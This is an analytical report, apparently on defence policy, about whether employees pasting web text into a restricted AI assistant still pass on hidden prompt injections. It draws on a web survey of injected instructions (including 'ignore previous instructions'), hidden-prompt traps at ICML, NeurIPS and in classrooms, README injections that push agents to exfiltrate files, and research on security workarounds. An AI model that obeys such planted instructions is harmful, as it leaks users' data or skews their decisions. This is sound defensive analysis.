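| Hidden PDF text layer | Yes, if selected | Yes, if the product extracts text | Does not apply | No | No |
| Invisible Unicode characters | Yes, in most programs | Yes, in most formats | Yes | No | No |
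| Added by a script during copying | Yes | No | Only as part of the script's code | No | No |
| Faint text in an image | No | Yes | Only if the person also uploads the image | Often | No |
| Ready-made prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Retyping removes the most hidden text, but few people will retype three suppliers' offers. A screenshot also leaves out most hidden text and is more practical for a short passage. Uploading a file is easiest for long documents, but it brings in nearly everything, including the hidden text.

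### How much ordinary copying leaves behind

The table does not show how common each kind of instruction is. The best evidence for web pages is the survey by Khodayari and Acharya, who searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. They confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages.

Of these, 10,779 (about 70%) were in parts of the page that a browser never displays. Most were in the technical headers that a server sends with a page. Ordinary copying leaves all of them behind, even if the person copying doesn't notice them.

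The other 4,608 were in the body of the page. When the researchers checked in January 2026, some had disappeared and a few pages would not load. Of those still present, 2,703 were hidden from view and only 236 were visible to a visitor. The most common way of hiding them was low contrast between text and background (2,397 cases). Tiny text was used in 1,358 cases, and many pages combined several methods. Someone who selects the entire page can pick up most of this hidden text, but selecting only the relevant paragraph makes that much less likely.

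Saving the page as a file is riskier. The file leaves out the headers, but it could contain instructions in the page's content or code, which account for 7,216 of the total, or 47%.

Injected instructions were also rare. Khodayari and Acharya found them on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages in the main collection, or about one in 124,000. At that rate, an employee who pasted 20 random pages every working day would come across one about every 25 years. Employees do not choose pages at random, though, and rates were higher in some categories, including shopping and job listings.

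Many of the instructions would do little harm even if they reached the assistant. More than half told AI systems to produce nonsense, such as random numbers, which a user would notice. Only 13 were meant to steal data. The purchasing officer has more reason to worry about the 1,040 that promoted a product or other content.

A browsing tool may also discard headers and comments before the model reads a page, so these figures do not show that pasting is 70% safer than browsing. Copying by hand offers no advantage when the tool would have discarded the same text. But some tools do read hidden text. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat's sidebar in Edge followed instructions that were on a page but invisible to the user.

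The instructions that survive copying may also be more effective. When Khodayari and Acharya gave pages to 13 models as plain text, the models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of trials, compared with 1.1% when the page's code was included. The code reveals that a line was hidden or in a comment, and copying removes those clues. Part of the difference, however, arose because about a fifth of the trials with page code failed when the input was too long for the model.

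The survey's count is a minimum because the researchers searched for 3,963 known phrases, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions", and could have missed instructions that were disguised, in another language or inside images. They also did not cover emails, private customer portals or documents that suppliers send directly, all of which office workers often paste from. The problem may be growing. Khodayari and Acharya cite a Google analysis that found a 32% increase in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026.

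Most of the instructions in the survey targeted automated systems that collect web pages, so they didn't need to survive copying. An attacker who expects employees to copy text by hand can use white text, invisible characters or a script that adds the instruction as they copy. The survey is therefore good evidence that employees will seldom pick up an instruction by accident from the open web, but much weaker evidence about attacks by a supplier who knows that a particular company's staff will paste the offer into an assistant.

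### Long pastes that turn into attachments

The chat box is the last place where a person might notice a line they did not mean to paste, but some products now remove that opportunity for long texts. Notebookcheck reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT began converting pastes of more than 5,000 characters into attachments for Plus, Pro and Business users. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the conversion now applies to all plans, with a threshold of 10,000 characters, or roughly 1,600 English words. Users can click "Show in text field" to put the text back into the message.

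Willison (2026) notes in *Pasted File Editor* that Claude's website and apps similarly turn large pastes into file attachments, and says he likes the feature. Some users dislike this kind of conversion. In *ChatGPT converts pasted text to file attachment*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that it makes long text harder to edit and asks for a way to turn it off permanently. In *UX/UI Issue*, on Google's developer forum, a user of Google AI Studio shares a script that prevents it.

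The change also matters for security. If the purchasing officer pastes a short product description, the supplier's white text will be readable in the chat box. But ChatGPT will turn a long page, with its menus and technical details, into an attachment, and the officer will see the hidden line only by opening it or moving the text back into the chat box. Few people would read 1,600 words in a small chat box anyway, so the change probably affects careful users more than careless ones.

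## How often people pass hidden instructions on, and whether they notice

An injected instruction that survives copying has an effect only if someone pastes it into an assistant and then uses the answer. Researchers can hardly test this by sending real attacks to unsuspecting office workers, but conference organisers and teachers have run something close to that experiment. They hid harmless instructions in documents, mostly to catch people using AI against the rules, and counted how often the effects appeared in the work people submitted.

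Three rates are easy to confuse: how often the purchasing officer carries the supplier's hidden line into the chat, how often the officer notices it (before pasting it or once it is in the chat box), and how often the officer passes the summary on to the manager without checking it. A trap that looks for traces in finished work doesn't measure any of these rates separately. It counts only the cases in which a person carried the instruction, the model followed it and the person left the result in place. It misses people who paste the instruction but then write their own text, even though they also carried it.

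### The trap at ICML 2026

The largest count comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where 17,886 reviewers assessed 24,661 papers. Some reviewers worked under a conservative rule that banned language models, and the rest under a permissive rule that let them use the models to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to follow the conservative one.

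For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 they had compiled, then hid text in the PDF telling any model that read it to include both phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). A person reading the PDF would not see this text, but if a reviewer uploaded the file to a chatbot, asked for a review and submitted the answer, the review would probably contain both phrases. The organisers searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had only reported finding the hidden text.

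The organisers caught and deleted 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model. Of these reviewers, 398 had to review in return for submitting their own papers, and the conference rejected 497 of those papers.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the 795 reviews as about 1% of the total, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use a model for some tasks. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a better denominator, the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the conservative rule. The trap caught about 1.5% of those.

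The rate per person is higher than the rate per review, because reviewing several papers gave each person several chances to be careless. About 63% of reviewers, or about 11,300 people, worked under the conservative rule, and the 506 are about 4.5% of that group. Only 51 of them left the phrases in more than half of their reviews, so the typical offender either used a model for only some papers or sometimes escaped detection.

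### Ruling out coincidence

A reviewer might use one of the phrases by chance, and with 53,000 reviews even unlikely coincidences matter. The organisers took their method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). It is designed to limit the chance of accusing even one innocent person, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate.

Ordinary AI-text detectors look for wording that models tend to use. Rao and colleagues object that someone who naturally writes that way would be falsely accused repeatedly. Drawing the phrases at random avoids this problem. Reviewers who never see the hidden text cannot adapt their wording to the draw, so the organisers can calculate the chance of a false match without assuming anything about how people write.

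Suppose that a human-written review happens to contain eight of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that both phrases drawn for that paper are among the eight is

(8 / 170,000) × (7 / 169,999) ≈ 1 in 516 million

If all 53,000 reviews were like this one, the chance of at least one false match would be only about 1 in 10,000. The eight is an invented number, but the organisers also calculated a family-wise error rate of 0.0001 for the real reviews.

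Using two phrases per paper makes it easy to flag reviews while keeping false matches rare. With one phrase, the threshold set by the usual statistical correction, Bonferroni, can't be met. The correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. In one of their checks, Rao and colleagues used an invented citation as the secret mark, chosen from 109,989 possibilities. To hold the family-wise error rate (the chance of even one false flag) at 0.001 across 28,028 reviews, the correction would allow each review a false-match chance of about 1 in 28 million. The actual chance with one citation is 1 in 109,989, which is far too high, so the corrected test could never flag a review.

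Their alternative tests all the reviews together. Let T be the total number of times candidate phrases appear across the reviews, and |W| the number of candidates. If people wrote all the reviews, the chance of at least one false flag is at most T / |W|. With 109,989 candidates, the organisers can flag every match at the 0.001 level if T is at most 109. If T is higher, they drop some reviews or phrases from the test until the condition holds, before looking at which phrase belongs to which paper.

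Rao, Kumar and colleagues also tested the method on real reviews in *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*. They found no false positives among 28,028 human-written reviews from a 2021 conference and 10,022 from 2024. A match at ICML is therefore very strong evidence that somebody gave the paper to a model, but the ICML figure leaves out many such cases.

### What the 1.5% leaves out

When the organisers tested leading models shortly before the submission deadline, most followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time, perhaps because adding two phrases does not interfere with writing a review. Some reviewers who submitted a model's text will have gone undetected because their model ignored the instruction or read the PDF in a way that missed it.

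Reviewers could also avoid being caught by finding and removing the hidden text, or by editing the phrases out of the answer without knowing what they were. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* makes the same point and treats the scheme as aimed at the most blatant copying. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the method still caught 506 people, even though it was public knowledge for almost the entire review period.

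That 2026 paper mentions editing as a remedy, but having another model do the editing seldom works. In tests on models from 2024, Rao and colleagues found that an invented citation requested in white text appeared in 98.6% of reviews. When they had a second model paraphrase marked reviews, over 94% kept the mark. A false certificate would probably remain in the purchasing officer's summary even after another assistant had polished it.

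The reviews written under the permissive rule show that a trap can miss many people who pass hidden instructions to a model. The same test matched about 2.9% of these roughly 34,000 reviews, and the organisers took no action over the matches. But in Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey after the review process ended, 91.5% of permissive-rule reviewers said they had used a language model. Among users under either rule, 66.5% had used one to understand the paper. Many of them must have given the model the PDF with its hidden instruction, yet the phrases seldom appeared in a review.

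This is partly because the instruction was about writing a review. A model asked only to explain a proof had no review to put the phrases in. Other reviewers wrote their own text and did not use the model's wording. These reviewers passed the instruction on, but it had no measurable effect.

A rough calculation separates carrying from passing on. Let c be the share of reviews for which someone gave a model the PDF and asked it for review text, a the share of those in which the model obeyed, and r the share of obedient answers whose two phrases stayed in the submitted review. The share that the trap catches is then

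f = c × a × r

For the permissive group, f is 2.9%. If a is 80%, then c × r is about 3.6%. In the survey, 16.2% of permissive-rule reviewers admitted using a model to draft an outline or parts of a review, which that rule also forbade. Taking 16.2% as c gives an r of about 22%, so roughly one in five people who asked for a draft would have left both phrases in place. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Some people may have drafted from their own notes without uploading anything, or used a model for only one of their papers, and either would make r higher. Others may not have admitted drafting with a model, which would make r lower.

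Among surveyed reviewers under the conservative rule, which forbade using a model, 22.5% admitted using one, even though the survey excluded everyone the organisers had caught. The trap therefore detected only a small part of the forbidden use, and it is unknown how many of the reviewers who passed hidden instructions to a model were caught.

These rates may be too low for an office where pasting is allowed, because reviewers under a ban had a reason to remove traces of a model from their text that employees with an approved assistant don't have. The rates also apply only to documents that contain an instruction. Every paper at ICML did, but Khodayari and Acharya found instructions on about one web page in 124,000.

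### Whether people check the answer

Kim and colleagues asked reviewers who had used a model how carefully they had read and verified its output. Of the 656 who answered, 83.7% said very or extremely carefully. However, the sample leaned towards conscientious people. It left out the reviewers whom the trap had caught, and 41% of the respondents who answered a question about awards had received the conference's top award for reviewing, compared with 25% of all reviewers.

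Even a careful reader could miss the ICML phrases, because the organisers wanted them to be inconspicuous. Leaving in a harmless technical phrase doesn't prove that someone failed to read the answer. Classroom traps can give better evidence of whether someone read it when the planted instruction asks for something absurd.

tbreak's *Professor Says Invisible AI Trap Caught 32 of 35 Students* describes one set by a history professor named Gibson at Alcorn State University in Mississippi. Gibson put white text inside a midterm question about the Industrial Revolution, telling any AI system to bring in Madagascar in a way that made no sense. By Gibson's account, 32 of 35 students in two classes handed in answers that did so. One included the words "Madagascar purple bicycle whispers to the ceiling." Gibson failed all 32 on that part of the exam and let them contest the grade, and two did.

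Anyone who read that answer before submitting it would have seen that something was wrong. If the account is accurate, nearly all of these students gave the hidden instruction to an AI assistant and submitted the result without reading it. But the numbers come from Gibson's own TikTok videos, and tbreak notes that nobody has checked them against the students' work.

Another history teacher, Will Teague, reported a much lower rate in a 2025 essay for HuffPost. A hidden instruction in an assignment exposed 33 of 122 essays, or 27%, as written with AI. Another 14 students admitted using AI when Teague gave them the chance, so this trap missed some users too.

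Neither case gives a rate that an employer could use. Both teachers reported on their own classes, and a teacher whose trap catches nobody has little reason to publish. Students may also care less about a midterm answer than a buyer cares about a pump. The gap between 27% and 91% suggests that the rate depends heavily on the people and the task. In the Madagascar case, people passed on a result that even a quick reading would have exposed, which makes it hard to rely on the user's final check.

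### Reviewers who saw the hidden text

Some people do notice hidden instructions. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another large machine-learning conference, set a similar trap in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the conference's hidden instructions asked for phrases such as "This work addresses the central challenge."

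Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents for reviewing, and the conversion made some of the hidden text visible. Auer assumed the paper's authors had planted it to manipulate AI reviewers and at first rejected the paper, but withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it on Reddit. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own paper.

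Auer made the discovery only by changing the format, which most people would have no reason to do. Pasting white text into a chat box can also reveal it, if the text is short enough to stay in the box and the person looks at it. A few ICML reviewers, however, told Kim and colleagues that they had used a language model to look for hidden instructions.

Auer's first reaction also shows that people can notice an instruction and still misjudge who wrote it. An employee who finds hidden text in a supplier's file may blame the colleague who forwarded it.

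Nobody can yet calculate from these stories how often people notice hidden instructions. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that discussing the hidden text in detail would make it less effective, and by early December 2026 the committee had published no count of the reviews the text caught. Readers will need to know which rule each reviewer was under to interpret any future count. The NeurIPS main-track handbook forbids sharing submissions with "unsanctioned LLMs", but that track also ran an experiment with approved AI support. NeurIPS (2026) bans all use of language models for reviewing on the evaluations and datasets track.

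### Instructions in plain view

Making hidden text visible helps only if people recognise an instruction when they read it. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Told Me to Do It* using README files, which explain how to install and use software. They added instructions, worded like ordinary setup steps, that would make an AI agent send private files to an attacker. One presented uploading a secret file as a sensible backup.

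The researchers recruited 15 people at a European university, all of whom had used README files before, and gave each of them three to review. They asked participants to mark any sentence that needed clarification, revision or removal, and did not mention security. In 53.3% of the 45 reviews, the participant did not comment on the planted text. In another 40%, the participant objected only to grammar or awkward wording. In the remaining three reviews (6.6%), the participant expressed a vague sense that something might be inappropriate but did not identify the instruction, and no participant in the study recognised it as an attack.

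The 40% who objected to the wording saw that the injected sentence was odd but took it for bad writing. Chang and colleagues' distinction between seeing an instruction and understanding it therefore applies to plain English as well as to encoded text. A more skilful attacker could remove the awkward wording, which was the only clue these readers picked up.

The zero should be treated with some caution because the sample was only 15 people. Even if 18% of similar readers could spot such an instruction, about one in twenty groups of 15 would include none of them. The participants were also aged 23 to 30 and had nothing to lose by missing an attack.

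Kao and colleagues asked participants to review the files for clarity, because telling them to look for attacks would have inflated the result. The test is therefore a fair imitation of someone reading for another purpose, such as a buyer looking for a price. It cannot show how well people would do after a warning, since no group received one. The participants did at least read the files to correct them, while many people paste a document into an assistant to avoid reading it.

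### What phishing trials suggest about training

The obvious remedy is to train people to notice hidden instructions. The best evidence on whether such training works comes from the fake phishing emails that companies have sent their staff for years. An employee who clicks the link in one sees a page explaining what they missed.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses an unusually careful trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, over eight months in 2023. Every employee received one test phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

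The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, averaged over the ten emails. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* reports an odds ratio of 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), which means training cut the odds of clicking by about a tenth. This effect is real but small compared with the differences between emails. A message about an Outlook password got clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change to the vacation policy got clicks from 30.8%.

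Training did little against the vacation email, the most persuasive message. In the control group, 31.0% clicked, and the rates in the trained groups ranged from 29.9% to 32.0%. The clearest relative improvement was on a warning about a compromised login, where the rate fell from 3.4% to around 1%. Employees apparently got better at spotting a familiar kind of scam that already fooled few of them. An injected instruction in a supplier's offer is more like the vacation email, because it appears in material that the employee expects and wants.

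A low rate in one month can also be misleading, because an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need an especially careless target. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the end of the eighth, 56% had done so at least once.

The results were weak partly because people ignored the training. More than half of the sessions lasted under 10 seconds, and fewer than 24% of the people who reached a training page formally completed it. Those who finished interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later test, but Ho and colleagues warn that these people may simply have been more careful already. The yearly security course made no detectable difference, as employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

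Phishing is an imperfect comparison. A phishing email contains a request, and the reader can examine the sender and the link before deciding whether to comply. The hidden line contains no request to the purchasing officer, who has already decided to paste the offer, so it is probably harder to notice. A habit such as reading pasted text in the chat box might still be easier to teach than the judgement needed to recognise a scam, but the phishing trials did not test such habits.

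Phishing exercises depend on telling employees immediately that they have clicked a test link, but an employee who pastes a hidden instruction into an AI assistant usually gets a normal-looking answer and may never learn that anything went wrong.

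## Whether people work around the restriction

An employee whose assistant has lost web access has four main options, which differ in how much they burden the employee and how they affect the risk from injected instructions.

| Response | Cost to the employee | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do without | The value of the task, or the time to do it unaided | The page's instructions reach no model |
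| Bring the text in by hand | Some time for every page | Instructions can still reach the model, but it has fewer ways to send data out |
| Switch the restriction off | A click, if the account allows it | The old connections return while it is off |
| Move to an unapproved tool | Setting up an account, and perhaps trouble if the employer finds out | A connected model may read the page where the organisation can't see it |

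We can roughly predict what people will do by comparing the effort each option takes for a particular task. Suppose that copying a page into the chat takes a minute. The purchasing officer can bring in three pump offers in three minutes, which is probably quicker than comparing them unaided, so the officer will probably paste them. A survey of sixty suppliers would take an hour of copying, and the assistant used to do that job by itself, so the officer may look at fewer suppliers or turn to another tool.

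If that is right, people will paste text mostly for small tasks, and fewer outside pages will reach the model than before. Whether they paste at all also depends on their settings. A user who can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat may find that easier than pasting even one page, while a member of a managed workspace may not have that option.

There is little direct evidence about restricted AI assistants, so most of the evidence below comes from studies of passwords, hospital scanners and a national ban on ChatGPT. These comparisons are all imperfect because people who share a password or skip a scan are breaking a rule, while someone who pastes a supplier's page into an approved assistant usually isn't.

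### Why employees bypass security rules

*Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999), a study of passwords at work, challenged the way security departments used to blame broken rules on careless users. Adams and Sasse collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half of them from one technology company, and then interviewed 30 people at that company and at a construction firm.

Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share could be higher. Employees who had to change passwords every month blamed the rule for this, because they could not remember so many. Some met the requirement by numbering their passwords, for example by adding 1, 2 and 3 to a name, but these were easy to confuse, which made employees more likely to write them down. The monthly change was supposed to limit the damage from a stolen password,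 but Adams and Sasse concluded that it reduced security overall.

The technology company also required individual passwords for work that people did in groups. Employees thought this made no sense and shared the passwords. Adams and Sasse found that having to work around one rule made people respect the other rules less. An employee who sees no point in cutting an assistant off from the web may likewise take less care over which confidential files they upload to it.

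Most users, however, were security-conscious when they could see a need for it. At the construction firm, where the threats were obvious, people took exemplary care of their own passwords. A manager elsewhere in the study, who had never seen any hacking, doubted that it was a problem. The need to guard against prompt injection is harder to see, since a successful attack can leave behind only a normal-looking summary. Employees also tended to consider customer databases and financial data less sensitive than personal information, which suggests that a purchasing officer might not expect an attacker to want to influence a price comparison.

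Nine years later, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) offered a more general account in *The Compliance Budget*. They interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended mainly on the drawbacks and benefits they experienced or expected for themselves, and those they perceived for the organisation. The "budget" is the amount of inconvenience a person will accept for the sake of security. Beautement and colleagues describe compliance as declining once a person reaches that threshold. An employer can try to move the threshold, but should also use the budget for the rules that matter most.

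People may also respond to the total effort asked of them, not just the effort of a single task. An employee might put up with copying one page but lose patience after copying twenty every day, particularly if the employer also demands frequent password changes. Compliance may therefore look good in the first week and worsen later. Seventeen interviews can support this explanation but cannot show when people lose patience, or whether that point is similar for different people.

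People who stop following a security rule may still care about security. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews with staff of a multinational company in the United States and Britain. All 118 interviewees understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. Where the official rules were too burdensome or impossible to follow, some invented their own precautions, which the researchers call shadow security. These might be weaker than the official rules, but they were the best compromise the employees could find between protecting information and doing their work.

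The 108 is probably flattering, since the participants volunteered through a company newsletter and described their own behaviour. But the idea applies well to pasting. A careful purchasing officer might paste only the price table or use a new chat that contains no internal figures. Both precautions reduce the risk, but a security department that only counted pastes would miss them. Another officer might think it careful to trust every document from a familiar supplier, but that would let this attack through.

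### What researchers saw in hospitals

Interviews depend on what people are willing to admit. Some of the best evidence on workarounds comes from hospital researchers who have watched staff at work.

For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, shadowed clinicians, and spoke to 19 security experts, IT managers and IT workers. They found that workarounds were the norm, that most went unnoticed, and that staff often taught them to newcomers as correct practice. Whole units shared a password taped to the device it protected. At one hospital, clinicians put Styrofoam cups over the sensors that logged them out when they walked away. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everybody's keyboard.

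The lost time helps to explain this. One physician used a dictation system that logged users out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. The physician estimated that these logins took up almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day. Someone with patients waiting would notice the delay immediately but could not easily see the benefit of the timeout.

Koppel and colleagues do not say what share of logins or shifts involved a workaround, so their study is better evidence of how people bypass controls than of how often they do. Research on barcode scanners gives some rates. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the package and the patient's wristband, and the system warns if either doesn't match the prescription. *Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) drew on observation, interviews, a hospital's own hazard analysis and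 logs of overridden warnings. It identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. For instance, nurses stuck patients' barcodes to computer carts and carried already scanned drugs for several patients at once.

*Study finds big gaps in barcode safety* (Today's Hospitalist) reports that nurses overrode warnings for 10.3% of the drugs in a study of nearly 308,000 drug administrations at five hospitals. Missing barcodes were among the causes.

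Direct observation produced a much higher figure. In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), observers accompanied 272 nurses on their rounds in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the observer was recording. Observers saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations (62.7%). The most common kind was a departure from the basic procedure, such as not scanning at all.

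The 10.3% and the 62.7% come from different countries and count different things, so the gap between them does not measure how much a log misses. But there is good reason to expect a lower figure from logs, because a nurse who scans a copied barcode from a cart gets no warning, which leaves no override to log. Similarly, an organisation that judges its AI restriction only by the assistant's settings log will not see an employee using another chatbot on a phone.

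Workload had the strongest association with workarounds in the Dutch study. With six or more patients per nurse, the odds of a workaround were 5.61 times those with five or fewer (95% confidence interval 2.90 to 10.83). The odds were 3.60 times as high on the evening round as on the morning one. The nurses' experience made no significant difference. If offices are similar, teams facing deadlines would probably do the most pasting and tool-switching, and a restriction tested in a quiet month may seem more effective than it is. However, the study can't prove that workload caused the workarounds, since busy wards may differ in other ways.

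The best reason for hope in the barcode research is that a control people often bypass can still prevent a lot of harm. Van der Veen and colleagues cite several studies in which medication errors fell substantially after hospitals introduced scanning, although their own earlier work linked workarounds to errors. This is less reassuring for prompt injection, because medication mix-ups are accidental, while an attacker can deliberately target people who paste text into the assistant.

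### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The service returned in late April. The ban was sudden and covered one country, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbours before and after it. They used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

The best-known result comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which followed over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days after the ban, Italian developers who listed an organisation published about 50% fewer software releases, meaning finished versions that other people can download. Only about 2.4% of these users published a release on a given day, and the ban lowered this by about 1.2 percentage points. There was no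 significant change in other measures of activity, or among users who listed no organisation.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced the paper that found the Italian ban halved output. Their larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. It found no significant overall change in output during the first four working days of the ban, though Italians did resolve somewhat fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers briefly became more productive, perhaps because ChatGPT had been distracting them or because its code then contained errors they struggled to find.

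A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), did find a loss. It covered 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Productivity, measured by new projects, code contributions and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban. The estimate for the first week alone was 8.7%, but the two figures are too imprecise to show that people adapted over time.

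The studies partly conflict, since both cover the first week, but they use different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues measured the amount of activity. If a programmer kept working every day but got less done, only the second measure would show the drop.

Both teams also checked whether people got around the ban. The simplest way was a virtual private network, or VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Google searches about VPNs jumped in Italy on the first working day of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate the rise at 52.2 percentage points on Google's index of search interest, which does not measure the share of Italians who searched. The effect faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found a working VPN or had given up.

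Evidence of actual use comes from Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. In the first week, the number of Italians using its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by roughly a tenth, while the number using the ordinary ones hardly changed. So some people did get round the ban, but the figures cover the whole population and do not show how many were ChatGPT users, let alone employees at work. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices, which may have limited much of the circumvention to homes and private machines.

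People who evade a ban also make its effects look smaller. Bonabi and colleagues explain that the average for Italy includes users who never really lost access. If a quarter of the Italian programmers had evaded the ban and lost no productivity, the 6.4% average fall would imply a fall of about 8.5% among the rest (6.4 divided by 0.75). The quarter is a hypothetical figure, because neither study had data on which programmers used a VPN.

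Investors seem to have expected the ban to hurt. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that Italian firms with more exposure to the technology underperformed less exposed firms by around 9% during the ban. This reflects what investors thought the technology was worth to a company and is little evidence of what employees did.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT is an imperfect guide to how people would respond if an assistant lost web access. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so people had had little time to build their work around it. The ban also removed the whole service, whereas an assistant without web access can still draft, summarise and calculate, so people have less reason to leave it. Pasting in text from the web is also easier than setting up a VPN. People would therefore probably switch to other tools less than they did in Italy,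 and copy more text by hand.

### Tasks that people drop

The 6.4% fall in Italian programmers' productivity suggests that workarounds replaced only part of what they had lost, even though GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, remained available throughout. If they had all found an equally good substitute at once, productivity would not have fallen. Some work took longer, and some was probably never done.

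The same study suggests that people may drop optional work first. During the ban, Italian programmers started using about 8% fewer new programming languages, though the estimate is only weakly significant. Learning a language is easier to skip than finishing a customer's project. In an office, the equivalent might be checking a fourth supplier or reading the background to a regulation. Dropping such tasks lowers the risk from injected instructions, because the pages never reach a model, but a purchasing officer who compares fewer offers may pay more for a pump.

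An available workaround may also go unused. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper describes an experiment by Chen and Yang (2019), who gave randomly chosen internet users in China free access to tools for bypassing censorship. Access alone did not increase their demand for uncensored information, but access combined with encouragement to use it did. However, the paper also describes a finding by Hobbs and Roberts (2018) that more people in China used such tools after the government suddenly blocked Instagram.

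Habit probably explains the difference. The Instagram users had lost something they already used, while the people in the experiment were offered something new. Employees who browsed through their assistant every day are more like the Instagram users. Those who seldom did may hardly notice the restriction, and counting them as successes would exaggerate how well people comply.

### Moving to an unapproved tool

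Of the four responses, moving to an unapproved tool can undermine the restriction the most. The employee may paste the supplier's page and the company's budget into a personal chatbot that still has web access. An injected instruction could then cause the chatbot to send out this private data, and the organisation's settings do not control the chatbot's access to the data or the web.

The survey of ICML reviewers showed that forbidden use of AI is common even among people who have agreed to a ban. Figures for ordinary workplaces are less precise. Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report on trust in AI. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, such as putting company information into public tools, and 57% said they had hidden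 their use.

These answers do not show what a restriction changes, because many of the employees may have had no approved assistant, and some would have used a personal account whatever their employer provided. The survey also relied on people to report their own misconduct, so it probably underestimates unapproved use. It does show that unapproved use is common to begin with, so here too only an increase after the restriction counts as displacement.

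Allowing pasting may reduce workarounds because it gives employees a permitted way to finish the task. Someone who can paste an offer into the approved assistant has less reason to open another one. A ban would keep injected instructions from entering through pasted text, but it would also make the approved assistant harder to work with. The research on passwords and hospitals suggests that some people would then switch to another assistant, most likely when short of time. Whether a ban helps or backfires could depend on how many switch, which is uncertain.

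### Separated networks and USB sticks

Some organisations have kept whole computers off the internet for years. Singapore announced in June 2016 that it would cut web access from public servants' roughly 100,000 work computers by May 2017. Officials could still browse on separate machines or on their own devices. A web page could no longer attack a work computer directly, but anyone who needed something from the web on that computer now had a reason to transfer it there.

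The policy's supporters gained a strong example two years later, when Singapore disclosed in July 2018 that attackers had stolen the personal data of about 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, its largest group of public hospitals and clinics. The health service had not yet separated its staff's computers from the internet, and it did so within days of the disclosure. One breach cannot show how much separation reduces risk or how much material officials carry between machines. But it suggests that leaving a large network connected has serious risks of its own, which are easy to overlook in an argument about workarounds.

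When a network has no outside connection, people often carry files in on USB sticks. For *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (2016), Tischer and colleagues left 297 sticks around a large university campus to test how readily people would use them. People took almost all of them and opened files on at least 45%, the first within six minutes. Most of those who explained their actions said they wanted to find the owner.

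Like human relays, the people who plugged in the sticks delivered an outsider's material because they wanted to help, a motive unrelated to the attack. The setting favoured the attacker more than a secure office would, since students had no rule against plugging in a stick and often used their own computers. But the wish to help would be just as strong at work, where colleagues routinely ask each other to summarise documents.

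Attackers have exploited this route against isolated networks. The security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malware built for such networks in *Jumping the Air Gap* (2021) and found that every one used USB drives to move data across the gap. Disconnecting the networks had not kept these attackers out, because they had planned for a person to carry the drives.

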